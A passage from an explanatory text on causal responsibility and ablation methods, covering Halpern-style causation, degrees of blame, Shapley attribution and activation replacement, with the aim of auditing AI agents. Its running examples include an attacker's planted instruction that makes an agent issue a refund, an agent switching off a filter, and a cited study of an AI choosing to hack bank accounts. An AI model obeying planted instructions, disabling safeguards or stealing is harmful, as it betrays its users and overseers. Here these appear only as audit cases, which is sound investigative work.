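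The full rerun is the right test of whether the first step made a difference, but its null result is ambiguous in the way described in the previous section. A's taking aim also has no overall effect in the case of the two assassins, because B would have fired. We can separate the cases with a witness. The death depends on A if we hold fixed that B did not fire, whereas the refund goes out whether or not the company installed a filter if we hold fixed that the agent switched it off.

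Causal chains can also fail because their links concern different features of the same event. Suppose someone throws potassium salts into a fireplace, the flames turn purple, and the purple fire ignites a curtain. The salts explain the fire's colour, but the curtain caught fire because of the heat. Similarly, an instruction to write in French may change an agent's plan, and the plan may lead to a refund that had nothing to do with the language.

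Even when an effect depends on a distant event, people may hesitate to hold anyone responsible. In one of Lewis's examples, he writes a strong reference that wins a candidate a job. This displaces a second candidate, who displaces a third, who moves to another university, meets a spouse there and has a child who later dies. Lewis counts the letter as a cause of the death, but one that depended on elaborate circumstances. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking, a cause is weaker the more unusual the circumstances it needs to have its effect, regardless of how many links are in the chain.

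The law also gives weight to later deliberate acts. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, both are causes of the fire. If Bob throws it maliciously, Anne is no longer a cause on Hart and Honoré's account. Removing the spill prevents the fire in both versions, so ablation would not distinguish them.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question of causation with a number. If a part is a cause under the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition, its degree of responsibility is

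1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that part. If the part is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Changing one vote leaves the result at 10–1, so no voter passes the but-for test. But if five of the others had voted against the candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and any remaining supporter could have reversed it by switching sides. So k = 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5 instead, each of the six winning voters is decisive, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

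These numbers add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure corrects for redundancy, but it doesn't separate causes from enabling conditions. The match and the oxygen both score 1, as does the refund agent's order lookup.

The result also depends on which changes the model permits. Halpern considers two voters who each control a block of votes and support the same winner. Suppose the first controls eight votes and the second fewer. If the first can split the block 4–4, the second becomes decisive after one change and has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The same would hold even if the first had 1,000 votes and the second had one. If each voter must cast the whole block for one candidate, as most US states do in the Electoral College, the second can never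 be decisive and has a degree of 0.

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility, because people can cause things they had no reason to expect. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, but none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

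Blame can also depend on what the person should have known. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Based on what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, in which case the degree of blame would be much higher. An auditor could similarly ask what a developer should have known before releasing an agent without testing it. The question makes no sense for a neuron or a training example, because neither has expectations.

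Another of their examples helps interpret noisy results. A farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches one. If spraying never prevents a cold, 20 of every 30 people who fall ill near a sprayed field would have fallen ill anyway, so the farmer's degree of blame after the fact is 1/3. Similarly, if removing an agent's step lowers the failure rate from 30% to 20%, the leave-one-out effect is only 0.1. But if a failure has happened and the step never prevents failures, the chance that the step made the difference is 1/3.

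### How people judge responsibility

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements follow these formulas. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants counted triangles in a briefly displayed picture, alongside three virtual teammates. In one version, the team won if at least one player answered correctly. When two or more players were correct, each received some credit, but less than if they had been the only one. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the ratings better than a simple but-for model.

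In another experiment, people judged teams that needed at least one of players A and B to succeed, along with both C and D. The table covers four cases in which A failed and the team lost.

| Who else failed | Other changes needed to make A decisive | Predicted responsibility of A | A's blame compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 2 | 1/3 | |
| C and D | 3 | 1/4 | Lower |
| B and D | 1 | 1/2 | No significant difference |
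| B | 0 | 1 | Higher |

When everyone failed, people blamed C and D more than A and B, although k was 2 for all four. One explanation is that people also consider criticality, or how much the team needed each player before anyone acted. Player C was indispensable, while B could substitute for A. In a further experiment, Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared predictions from criticality and pivotality, their term for how close a player came to being decisive. A model using both had a typical error of 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 21 for pivotality alone and 26 for criticality alone.

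What a person knows also matters, as Chockler and Halpern's account of blame would suggest. In a competition between teams of three athletes, people gave the last athlete less credit or blame if the first two had already settled the result. This happened only when the people judging had learned that the last athlete knew the earlier scores.

Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, examined whether people consider how easily someone else could have done the job. A carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together, and the village has up to three spare workers of each kind. If each of n spares would have been available with probability p, the chance of finding a replacement is

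1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula predicts that the first spare reduces responsibility most, and the ratings followed that pattern. The experiment had 100 participants, half of whom judged gears in a machine instead of workers. The correlation between predicted and average ratings was 0.99 for workers and 0.96 for gears. But the differences were small, and a model in which all contributors are equally responsible better fitted the ratings of 31 participants. Wu and Gerstenberg note that this experiment can't rule out a simpler tendency to spread responsibility over a larger group.

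The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), which reports five studies about an AI system that steals money by hacking bank accounts. In one study, a user told the AI to hack the accounts, told it only to make money, or gave it no such goal. Just over 50 people read each version and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without the user's contribution and without the AI's, which is in effect a but-for question.

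| What the AI decided for itself | Cause: user / AI | Blame: user / AI | Likelihood of loss without: user / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 24 / 22 |
| The method | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 41 / 19 |
| The goal and the method | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 48 / 29 |

In the first version, people thought removing the user would have had about the same effect as removing the AI, yet their blame ratings for the two differed by 40 points. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse.

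They also swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, so the human received the higher rating whether giving the order or carrying it out. When the AI asked only for money and the person chose to hack, the person's causal rating was above 90 and the AI's was below 30.

Two further studies found that the way a story divides up the people and systems involved can change their ratings. Adding a developer who had neglected safety testing, or ignored its results, reduced the ratings for the user but had little effect on those for the AI. In the version where the AI chose the method, describing it as a language model plus a tool that carried out its plans cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. The stories were short and fictional and covered one kind of crime, and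 the participants were from the UK and the US. Even so, an investigator who divides a system into more components may lead readers to hold the people involved less responsible.

### Whether causal share should settle blame

In many psychological models of blame, an observer first decides whether someone caused the harm, then considers what the person foresaw and intended. Some researchers, including Knobe and the psychologist Mark Alicke, argue that moral judgements influence causal ones, as the study of the pens suggests. Some regard this influence as a bias that comes from wanting to blame someone, while Hitchcock and Knobe think it helps people decide what to change. If it is a bias, using people's causal judgements to determine blame counts the wrongdoing twice. Ablation has an advantage here because the rerun does not depend on what the auditor thinks of the step.

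Chockler and Halpern do not claim that their numbers are enough to answer moral questions. Their definitions leave out the alternatives a person had and most of what the person intended. They consider President Truman partly responsible and to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that a moral judgment of his decision would also have to consider what else he could have done. People can also be responsible for harm that someone else caused, as when a manager answers for an employee.

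The law does not always divide responsibility by causal contribution. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, rather than $50, if Billy has no money. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but Chockler and Halpern expect that a court would probably still hold him partly responsible.

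## Removing parts together and dividing the credit

When Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's bottle at the same moment, the bottle still breaks if either throw alone is removed, but it doesn't break if both are. Removing several parts together, called joint ablation, can therefore reveal causes that single removals miss. But it measures the effect of the whole group, and an investigator often wants a figure for each member.

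With only two parts, an investigator can try every combination. Here v(1) is the outcome when only part 1 is present, v(1,2) is the outcome when both are, and v(0) is the outcome when neither is. Either part alone causes an OR failure, such as the fire in the dry forest, while an AND failure, such as the fire in the wet forest, needs both.

| | OR failure | AND failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part present, v(0) | 0 | 0 |
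| Only part 1, v(1) | 1 | 0 |
| Only part 2, v(2) | 1 | 0 |
| Both parts, v(1,2) | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each part | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of adding each part alone | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

An investigator who only removes parts one at a time gets two zeros for the OR failure and may conclude that neither part matters. Someone who only adds single parts to an empty run makes the same mistake about the AND failure. The joint ablation gives 1 for both failures, so it shows that the pair matters but not how the two parts work together.

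### Full runs and empty runs

Removing a part from a full run tests whether the part was necessary, given everything else in the run, while restoring it to an empty run tests whether it was sufficient. Researchers who study neural networks call the removal "noising" and the restoration "denoising".

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter also runs the model on a "corrupted" prompt, "The Louvre is in". Noising copies a component's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run to check whether the model still prefers "Rome". Denoising copies the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run to check whether "Rome" comes back. The Louvre run lacks the Colosseum but is not otherwise empty. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location,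 so neither test will find components that handle those shared features.

Denoising can also give a late component too much credit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its restored activation already contains the results of every earlier step. In the same way, inserting the refund tool call into a harmless run would be enough to send the money, although the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

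In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both tests to classify the connections inside a network. If only noising finds a connection, they assign it to an AND gate. If only denoising finds it, they assign it to an OR gate. If both do, they assign it to a third type, the ADDER, in which each part contributes its own amount to a total. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains the pattern by where each test starts. Denoising starts with everything switched off, whereas noising starts with everything switched on, so losing one part is enough to break an AND gate.

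The two tests must be equally strict, or some ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND or OR. In the language models that Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joined paths for different functions required for the task.

An investigator can also test whether a whole group of components is sufficient for a behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, describes setting every component to zero except a proposed circuit, then checking whether the circuit can still produce the behaviour. Other circuits may also pass this test, as each of the two parts would in an OR failure.

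### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value is the best-known way to turn the results for groups into a score for each part. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to find a fair division of the money that several producers had earned together. Imagine adding the parts one at a time, in a random order, and crediting each with the change in the outcome when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

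φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, and the sum covers every group S that does not include part i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues list the axioms behind the formula in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Under symmetry, two parts that add the same amount to every group get the same score. Under the dummy axiom, a part that never changes anything gets 0. Under additivity, a part's score on the sum of two outcome measures is the sum of its scores on each. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole effect, v(all parts) − v(0), that satisfies all three axioms.

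In the OR failure, whichever part is added first causes the failure and gets a credit of 1, and the other gets 0. Each part is added first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. In the AND failure, the credit goes to whichever part is added last, and the values are again 0.5 each. With two parts, the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out effect and the effect of adding the part alone. These effects are 0 and 1 in the OR failure and 1 and 0 in the AND failure, so the average is 0.5 in both.

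This corrects the two misleading zeros, but it also discards the difference between AND and OR failures, which an overseer needs to know. Fixing either part prevents the next AND failure, while preventing the next OR failure requires fixing both. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes the two cases, giving each part 1/2 in the OR failure and 1 in the AND failure, but those numbers are not shares of a total.

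An interaction term recovers the missing information from the same four runs:

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(0)

For the OR failure, this term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for the AND failure it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. The term is negative when the parts can substitute for each other and positive when they depend on each other. If each part independently adds 0.5 to the outcome, the term is 0, but the Shapley values are still 0.5 each.

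Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among people, and score a group by whether its members could have prevented the outcome. Scoring groups this way turns an OR failure into an AND failure and the reverse, but leaves the Shapley values unchanged. In one example, three accident victims need first aid and four bystanders could each help one of them. Only one bystander helps, and someone dies. Saving everyone would have taken two more helpers, so none of the other three bystanders could have prevented the death alone, but any two of them could have together. Each of the three gets 1/3 of the responsibility.

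Now suppose that the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved everyone by stepping forward, and the second and fourth could have done so together. The third bystander makes the difference in four of the six orders in which the three could arrive, and so gets 2/3 of the credit, while the other two get 1/6 each. The formula can therefore credit influence over others, provided that the investigator includes that influence when working out what each group could do.

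### The same table for two different histories

Suppose Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, instead of at the same moment. The bottle still survives if neither child throws and breaks if either or both do. These four outcomes are the same as in the OR failure, so overdetermination and preemption have the same table.

The leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value and the interaction term use only those four outcomes, so none of them can distinguish the two cases. In both cases, removing either throw alone has an effect of 0, removing both throws has an effect of 1, and the interaction term is −1. The Shapley value gives Billy half the credit even when his rock never touched the bottle. Repeating the runs would only measure the same four outcomes more precisely, and any other formula that used only those outcomes would have the same problem. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility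 can distinguish the two cases, but only with a causal model that records whose rock hit.

Halpern compares such a record to the evidence in a murder trial, where a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left, where A was standing, or that the victim died a few seconds before B's bullet could have arrived. Halpern also considers recording the outcome as "shattered by Suzy's rock" or "shattered by Billy's rock", but says this borders on cheating, because we would already have to know the cause to fill in the value.

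A table of reruns can't establish how the outcome came about in the actual run, but an auditor can usually find evidence of this in the log. If two agents both try to issue a refund, the payment system's record can show whose request moved the money and whose it rejected as a duplicate. The log alone can't establish what would have happened if one of the agents had been absent.

In another example, the bank rejects Alice's loan application if she is a woman, has bad credit or both, so removing those two facts singly and together gives the OR outcomes. Each fact gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although the bank never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues report that SHAP, a popular tool that applies Shapley values to a model's input features, also tends to split responsibility roughly evenly. They tested their own measure on a version in which the bank checks the credit of 20% of women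 and 90% of men. Without a witness, the measure ranked Alice's credit above her gender, by 0.240 to 0.210. When they allowed the result of the credit check as a witness, it ranked her gender above her credit, by 0.263 to 0.199.

Baier and colleagues defend treating Suzy and Billy equally. They imagine two assassins who shoot the same person, each unaware of the other, and argue that both would be morally and legally responsible even if one bullet arrived first. They also object to Halpern's supposition that Billy's rock does not hit the bottle, because a rock, unlike an agent, could not have chosen differently.

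This is a sensible way to judge what each assassin did, but it doesn't identify which bullet killed the victim. An auditor deciding which agents to restrict might well prefer Baier and colleagues' answer, since either agent could cause the next loss. It would be the wrong answer for an auditor who has to report which agent's request emptied the account.

### The cost of trying every combination

Testing every combination of n parts takes 2^n runs, so 10 parts need 1,024 runs and 20 need more than a million. An investigator who averages over random variation has to repeat each run. Baier and colleagues show that computing their responsibility values is in #P, a class of counting problems that includes many with no known fast solution.

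The usual shortcut is to sample random orders. For each one, the investigator starts with an empty run, adds the parts one at a time and records how much each changes the outcome. If every change is 0 or 1, then 100 orders give a standard error of at most 0.05. With 20 parts, that takes about 2,000 runs.

Sampling works less well when an effect appears only in a few combinations. Urbaniak and colleagues, who sample possible witnesses rather than orders, acknowledge that finding a rare dependency can take as much work as an exhaustive search. But in their benchmark, with an hour of computing time, the exhaustive search for actual causes timed out at 17 variables, while sampling identified the correct cause 85% of the time with 89.

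Testing only pairs takes fewer tests than trying every combination, 190 for 20 parts. This finds a part and its single backup, but if any one of three parts is enough to produce the outcome, removing two leaves the third, and the outcome doesn't change.

A greedy search takes even less computation. It removes one part, leaves it out if the outcome does not change, and moves on to the next. In an OR failure, the search discards part 1 because part 2 is still there, then keeps part 2 because no other part is left to cause the outcome. If it had started with part 2, it would have kept part 1 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this is why greedy searches for circuits recover only some of an OR gate. To check for this, an investigator can return to the full process and remove only the parts that the search kept. If the outcome still happens, the search discarded a backup.

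### Objections to Shapley attribution

Most of the published criticism concerns explanations of a model's predictions from its input features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, as different combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour to measure and how to summarise the effects. The Shapley formula determines only how the effects are summarised. Some objections are to the formula and others to the numbers that people put into it.

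Kumar and colleagues show that the formula's results depend on how an investigator divides a process into parts. Suppose a dataset records part 2 twice, under different names, and either copy gives the model the same information. In the OR failure, part 1's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and each copy also gets 1/3. In the AND failure, part 1's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and each copy gets 1/6. The model behaves as it did before. An auditor who logs one agent action as two steps could change the shares in the same way.

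Frye and colleagues respond by using only orders in which causes come before their effects. The second copy then gets no credit if the first caused it. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores now depend on how much the investigator already knows about the causes.

They also doubt that averaging over every group produces the kind of explanation people want. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, which is necessary, even when they know which mutation was involved. For a beetle with both mutations, the formula gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, as in the AND failure with a duplicated part. The formula therefore gives the most credit to the cause people prefer, but it is hard to say what anyone learns from the 1/6.

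A high Shapley value also doesn't show what to change. Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. Someone with x = 1 gets the maximum score of 2, compared with an average of 0, so x has a Shapley value of +2. Any change to x would lower that person's score, though the positive value might lead them to think that raising x would help. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release.

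*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example where the feature that determines a prediction scores 0. The model has two features, each of which can be 0 or 1. If feature 1 is 1, the model outputs 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is 1, and −0.5 when it is 0. The prediction to be explained is the output when both features are 1.

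In SHAP's theory, v is the average output when we fix some features and let the others vary. This gives v(0) = 0.75, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1.25 and v(1,2) = 1. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it arrives first and subtracts 0.25 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its value is 0.25 and it gets all the credit, even though it made no difference to this prediction.

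The same researchers propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing v (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025, *The Explanation Game*). In Létoffé and colleagues' version, v is 1 if fixing a group of features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top-ranked features under the old and new scores, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset about irises and 0 on images of handwritten digits. Their claim that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods fits the digits but not the irises.

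The new scores are hard to compute exactly. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also proposes alternatives to SHAP, but points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple models. Any measure that always separates relevant features from irrelevant ones must therefore be slow in some cases. The new definition of v also would not help with Billy, because either throw guarantees a broken bottle and the scores are still 0.5 each.

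In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use a causal model to decide which part of an effect to divide using Shapley values. In their simulation, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. They use Shapley values to divide only the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI. The calculation relies on assumptions about how chance events would have turned out after a different decision, and they acknowledge that observations alone can't settle whether those assumptions are correct.

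## Choosing what replaces the removed part

Computing the leave-one-out effect or the Shapley value requires the outcome of a run in which some part is absent, but many parts can't simply be deleted. Later layers use an attention head's output, so the calculation can't continue without some numbers in its place. Where deletion is possible, it can remove more than intended. If the refund auditor deletes the attacker's whole message, the agent has no message to answer and issues no refund, but deleting an honest customer's request would have the same effect. To test the planted instruction, the auditor has to keep the rest of the message and either cut the instruction or swap it for a harmless sentence.

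"Without the part" therefore has no definite meaning until the investigator picks a replacement value. Jane's half dose of poison raised the same problem, because whether she was a cause depended on what Julie might have given instead.

### Replacing an activation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacements and adds a new one, listed last in this table.

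| Replacement | What the investigator inserts | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The loss of the whole output, including anything that is the same on every input |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | The loss of whatever varies between inputs |
| Noise | The original value plus a random disturbance | Sensitivity to a less precise value |
| Resampled | The value from another input, chosen at random | The effect of information about the wrong input |
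| Matched input | The value from a near-copy of the input | The effect of the difference between the two inputs |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average | The smallest loss possible when the component says nothing about the input |

Suppose a head's output is always between 9 and 11. Replacing it with the mean of 10 removes only the variation, but replacing it with 0 also removes a constant that later layers may rely on. For this reason, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the two tests as measuring different kinds of importance. Mueller considers zero unprincipled unless it is the unit's default value. Zero is the default for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-describes a network's activity using many features that are mostly off.

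Taking the replacement from a matched input gives the narrowest test. With the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, for example, it misses components that handle what the two prompts share. That is appropriate for studying how the model distinguishes the landmarks, but not for studying why it answers with a city. Li and Janson add that someone has to design each set of pairs by hand, and that suitable pairs may not exist for broad behaviours.

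Their own method starts from the observation that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is what the investigator wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the network treats the input as a different one or as unlike anything it met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant a* with the lowest average loss:

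a* = the a that minimises E[ loss(output with the component set to a, original output) ]

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*, the least damaging constant. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best of them. If zero or the mean does more damage than a*, the excess must come from spoofing, because a* also contains no information about the particular input.

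Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and Mary gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, substituting the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as substituting the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as substituting zero. By this measure, most of the damage found with the usual methods came from spoofing.

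The optimal constant isn't perfectly neutral either. Li and Janson accept that every available value may convey some information to the network. The constant also depends on the test sentences. If nine in ten of them had the same answer, the optimal constant might supply that answer and make the component look unimportant.

### States the network never enters

Suppose a network records a compass direction in two neurons whose values, x and y, always lie on the circle x² + y² = 1. Both values average 0 over all directions, so mean ablation of the pair, like zero ablation, moves them to the centre of the circle, a state that corresponds to no direction and that the network never enters by itself.

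Resampling a single neuron doesn't solve the problem. If one run has the values (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), keeping x from the first and taking y from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The investigator can stay on the circle by copying both neurons from the same run, but this gives the network a definite but wrong direction.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states will, with enough swaps, produce an unnatural state unless the natural states form a box aligned with the axes, so that each coordinate can vary independently. They also found that three common intervention methods shifted the states of real networks away from the natural ones.

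An unnatural state does no harm if later layers ignore how it differs from natural states. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which such a state is seriously misleading. The network has three hidden units and outputs class A if any of them is active. Real examples of A activate the first or second unit, examples of B activate none, and no real example activates the third. An experimenter adds the average difference between A states and B states to two B states. The network now outputs A for both, which seems to confirm that the experimenter has found how it recognises A. But in one of the two cases, the whole signal comes from the third unit, which plays no part in recognising any real A.

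A replacement can also go too far in a familiar direction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study models that judge whether a statement is true, using pairs of statements that differ in one fact. They place every replacement value v on a single scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the component's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. The original value has λ = 1, the midpoint has λ = 0 and the other statement's value has λ = −1. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives λ = −3. An investigator who meant to remove the signal for "true" has then inserted an exaggerated signal for "false".

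An investigator can avoid unnatural states by changing the input instead. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, gradually alters a network's input until the chosen neurons fall silent, so every state along the way is one the network can reach. But other neurons change as well, including some that the chosen ones could not have influenced. In one of Bleher's small test networks, the method links early and late neurons in both directions, although signals travel only forwards. The method shows which neurons change together, but isolating one neuron's effect still requires intervening on that neuron directly.

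### Removing words and pixels

Inputs raise the same difficulty. Covert's survey of removal-based explanations, written with Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, gives a general way to describe it. A model f needs a value for every feature, so each explanation method has to extend f to a function F that gives an output when only a subset S is known. Some methods fill the gaps with a default value. Others average over possible values, ideally those that are plausible given the known features:

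F(S) = E[ f(X) | the features in S have their actual values ]

Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's age and years of employment, and the applicant is 19. If we remove the employment record by drawing replacements from all applicants, we may create a 19-year-old who has worked for 30 years. The conditional average avoids this by drawing only from other 19-year-olds, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. If the model used only years of employment, fixing the age would still change the conditional average, because age predicts employment. The conditional average measures how informative a feature is about the output, whether or not the model uses that feature.

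A common way to remove part of an image is to paint over its pixels with black or an average colour. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that this adds a new signal, such as a grey or black dot. For text, the paper replaces words with a special mask token and maintains that this avoids the problem.

Whether a replacement token represents missing information depends on how the model was trained. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a diffusion language model learns to treat the mask as missing information because it is trained to fill in masked words. Models that generate text one word at a time don't get this training, and they don't treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information.

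Deleting the word outright has a different drawback, which is that it can reverse the meaning of the sentence. Deleting "not" from "the refund is not authorised" leaves a fluent sentence that authorises the refund. To replace a step in a model's reasoning, an auditor can use on-policy resampling, which produces a step the model might have written. A designer who deletes an agent from a team also has to decide what its teammates receive instead.

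### Removing and retraining

When a classifier fails on a picture with its most important pixels blacked out, the cause may be the missing pixels, or it may be the black patches, which were not in its training images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate these explanations. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image and replaced a share of the highest-ranked ones with a constant average colour, in both the training and the test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that the patches in the test images would be familiar from training. If the attribution method had found informative pixels, the new network should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels removed.

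Several popular attribution methods did no better than the random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it. The random removals also showed that images repeat much of their information. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network retrained with a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for intact images.

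The main objection is that retraining produces a different network from the one the investigator set out to explain. Suppose the original recognises a bird by its beak. A network retrained on images without beaks may learn to use the feet and do just as well. ROAR would then count the beak as unimportant, although the original relied on it. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) draws the same distinction for telescope data. Tests on a trained model show which features it relies on, while retraining shows how much performance would fall if a feature were unavailable.

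In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues identified another problem, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. A network can learn to recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy estimates based on the neighbouring pixels, which makes its outline harder to detect. ROAD also skips the retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation and means that the original network is tested, but the result depends on the quality of the filling.

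### How much the choice changes the ranking

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared replacement values directly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. On the task with Mary and John, they ranked the connections in language models by importance, using the same fast approximation each time and changing only the replacement value. They then kept the highest-ranked connections, ablated the rest and measured how far the resulting behaviour was from the full model's. The score is this distance averaged over several circuit sizes, and 0 is perfect.

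| Replacement used for the ranking | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Matched input | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Every row used the same final measurement, so the scores can differ only because the rankings did. The choice mattered a great deal for GPT-2 Small but hardly at all for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the matched inputs had an advantage because the final measurement also used them. The table therefore shows that the rankings disagree, but not which one is right.

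Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 Small's components using each replacement method and compared each ranking with the one from matched inputs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant.

A circuit can depend on the replacement used to find it. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a circuit with only 0.43% of a model's connections and a faithfulness score of 0.95, where 1 matches the full model. The same circuit performed poorly when the researchers used zeros or means as replacements instead of values from matched inputs.

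In other experiments the choice makes little difference, sometimes because the average activation is close to zero, so zero and mean ablation insert nearly the same number. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods in seven language models. The correlation was at least 0.988 in the five models where the average activation was close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero.

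We can't assume that one replacement always does less damage than another. Mean ablation usually did less damage than zero ablation in Li and Janson's experiment, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found the reverse in image classifiers.

### Controls

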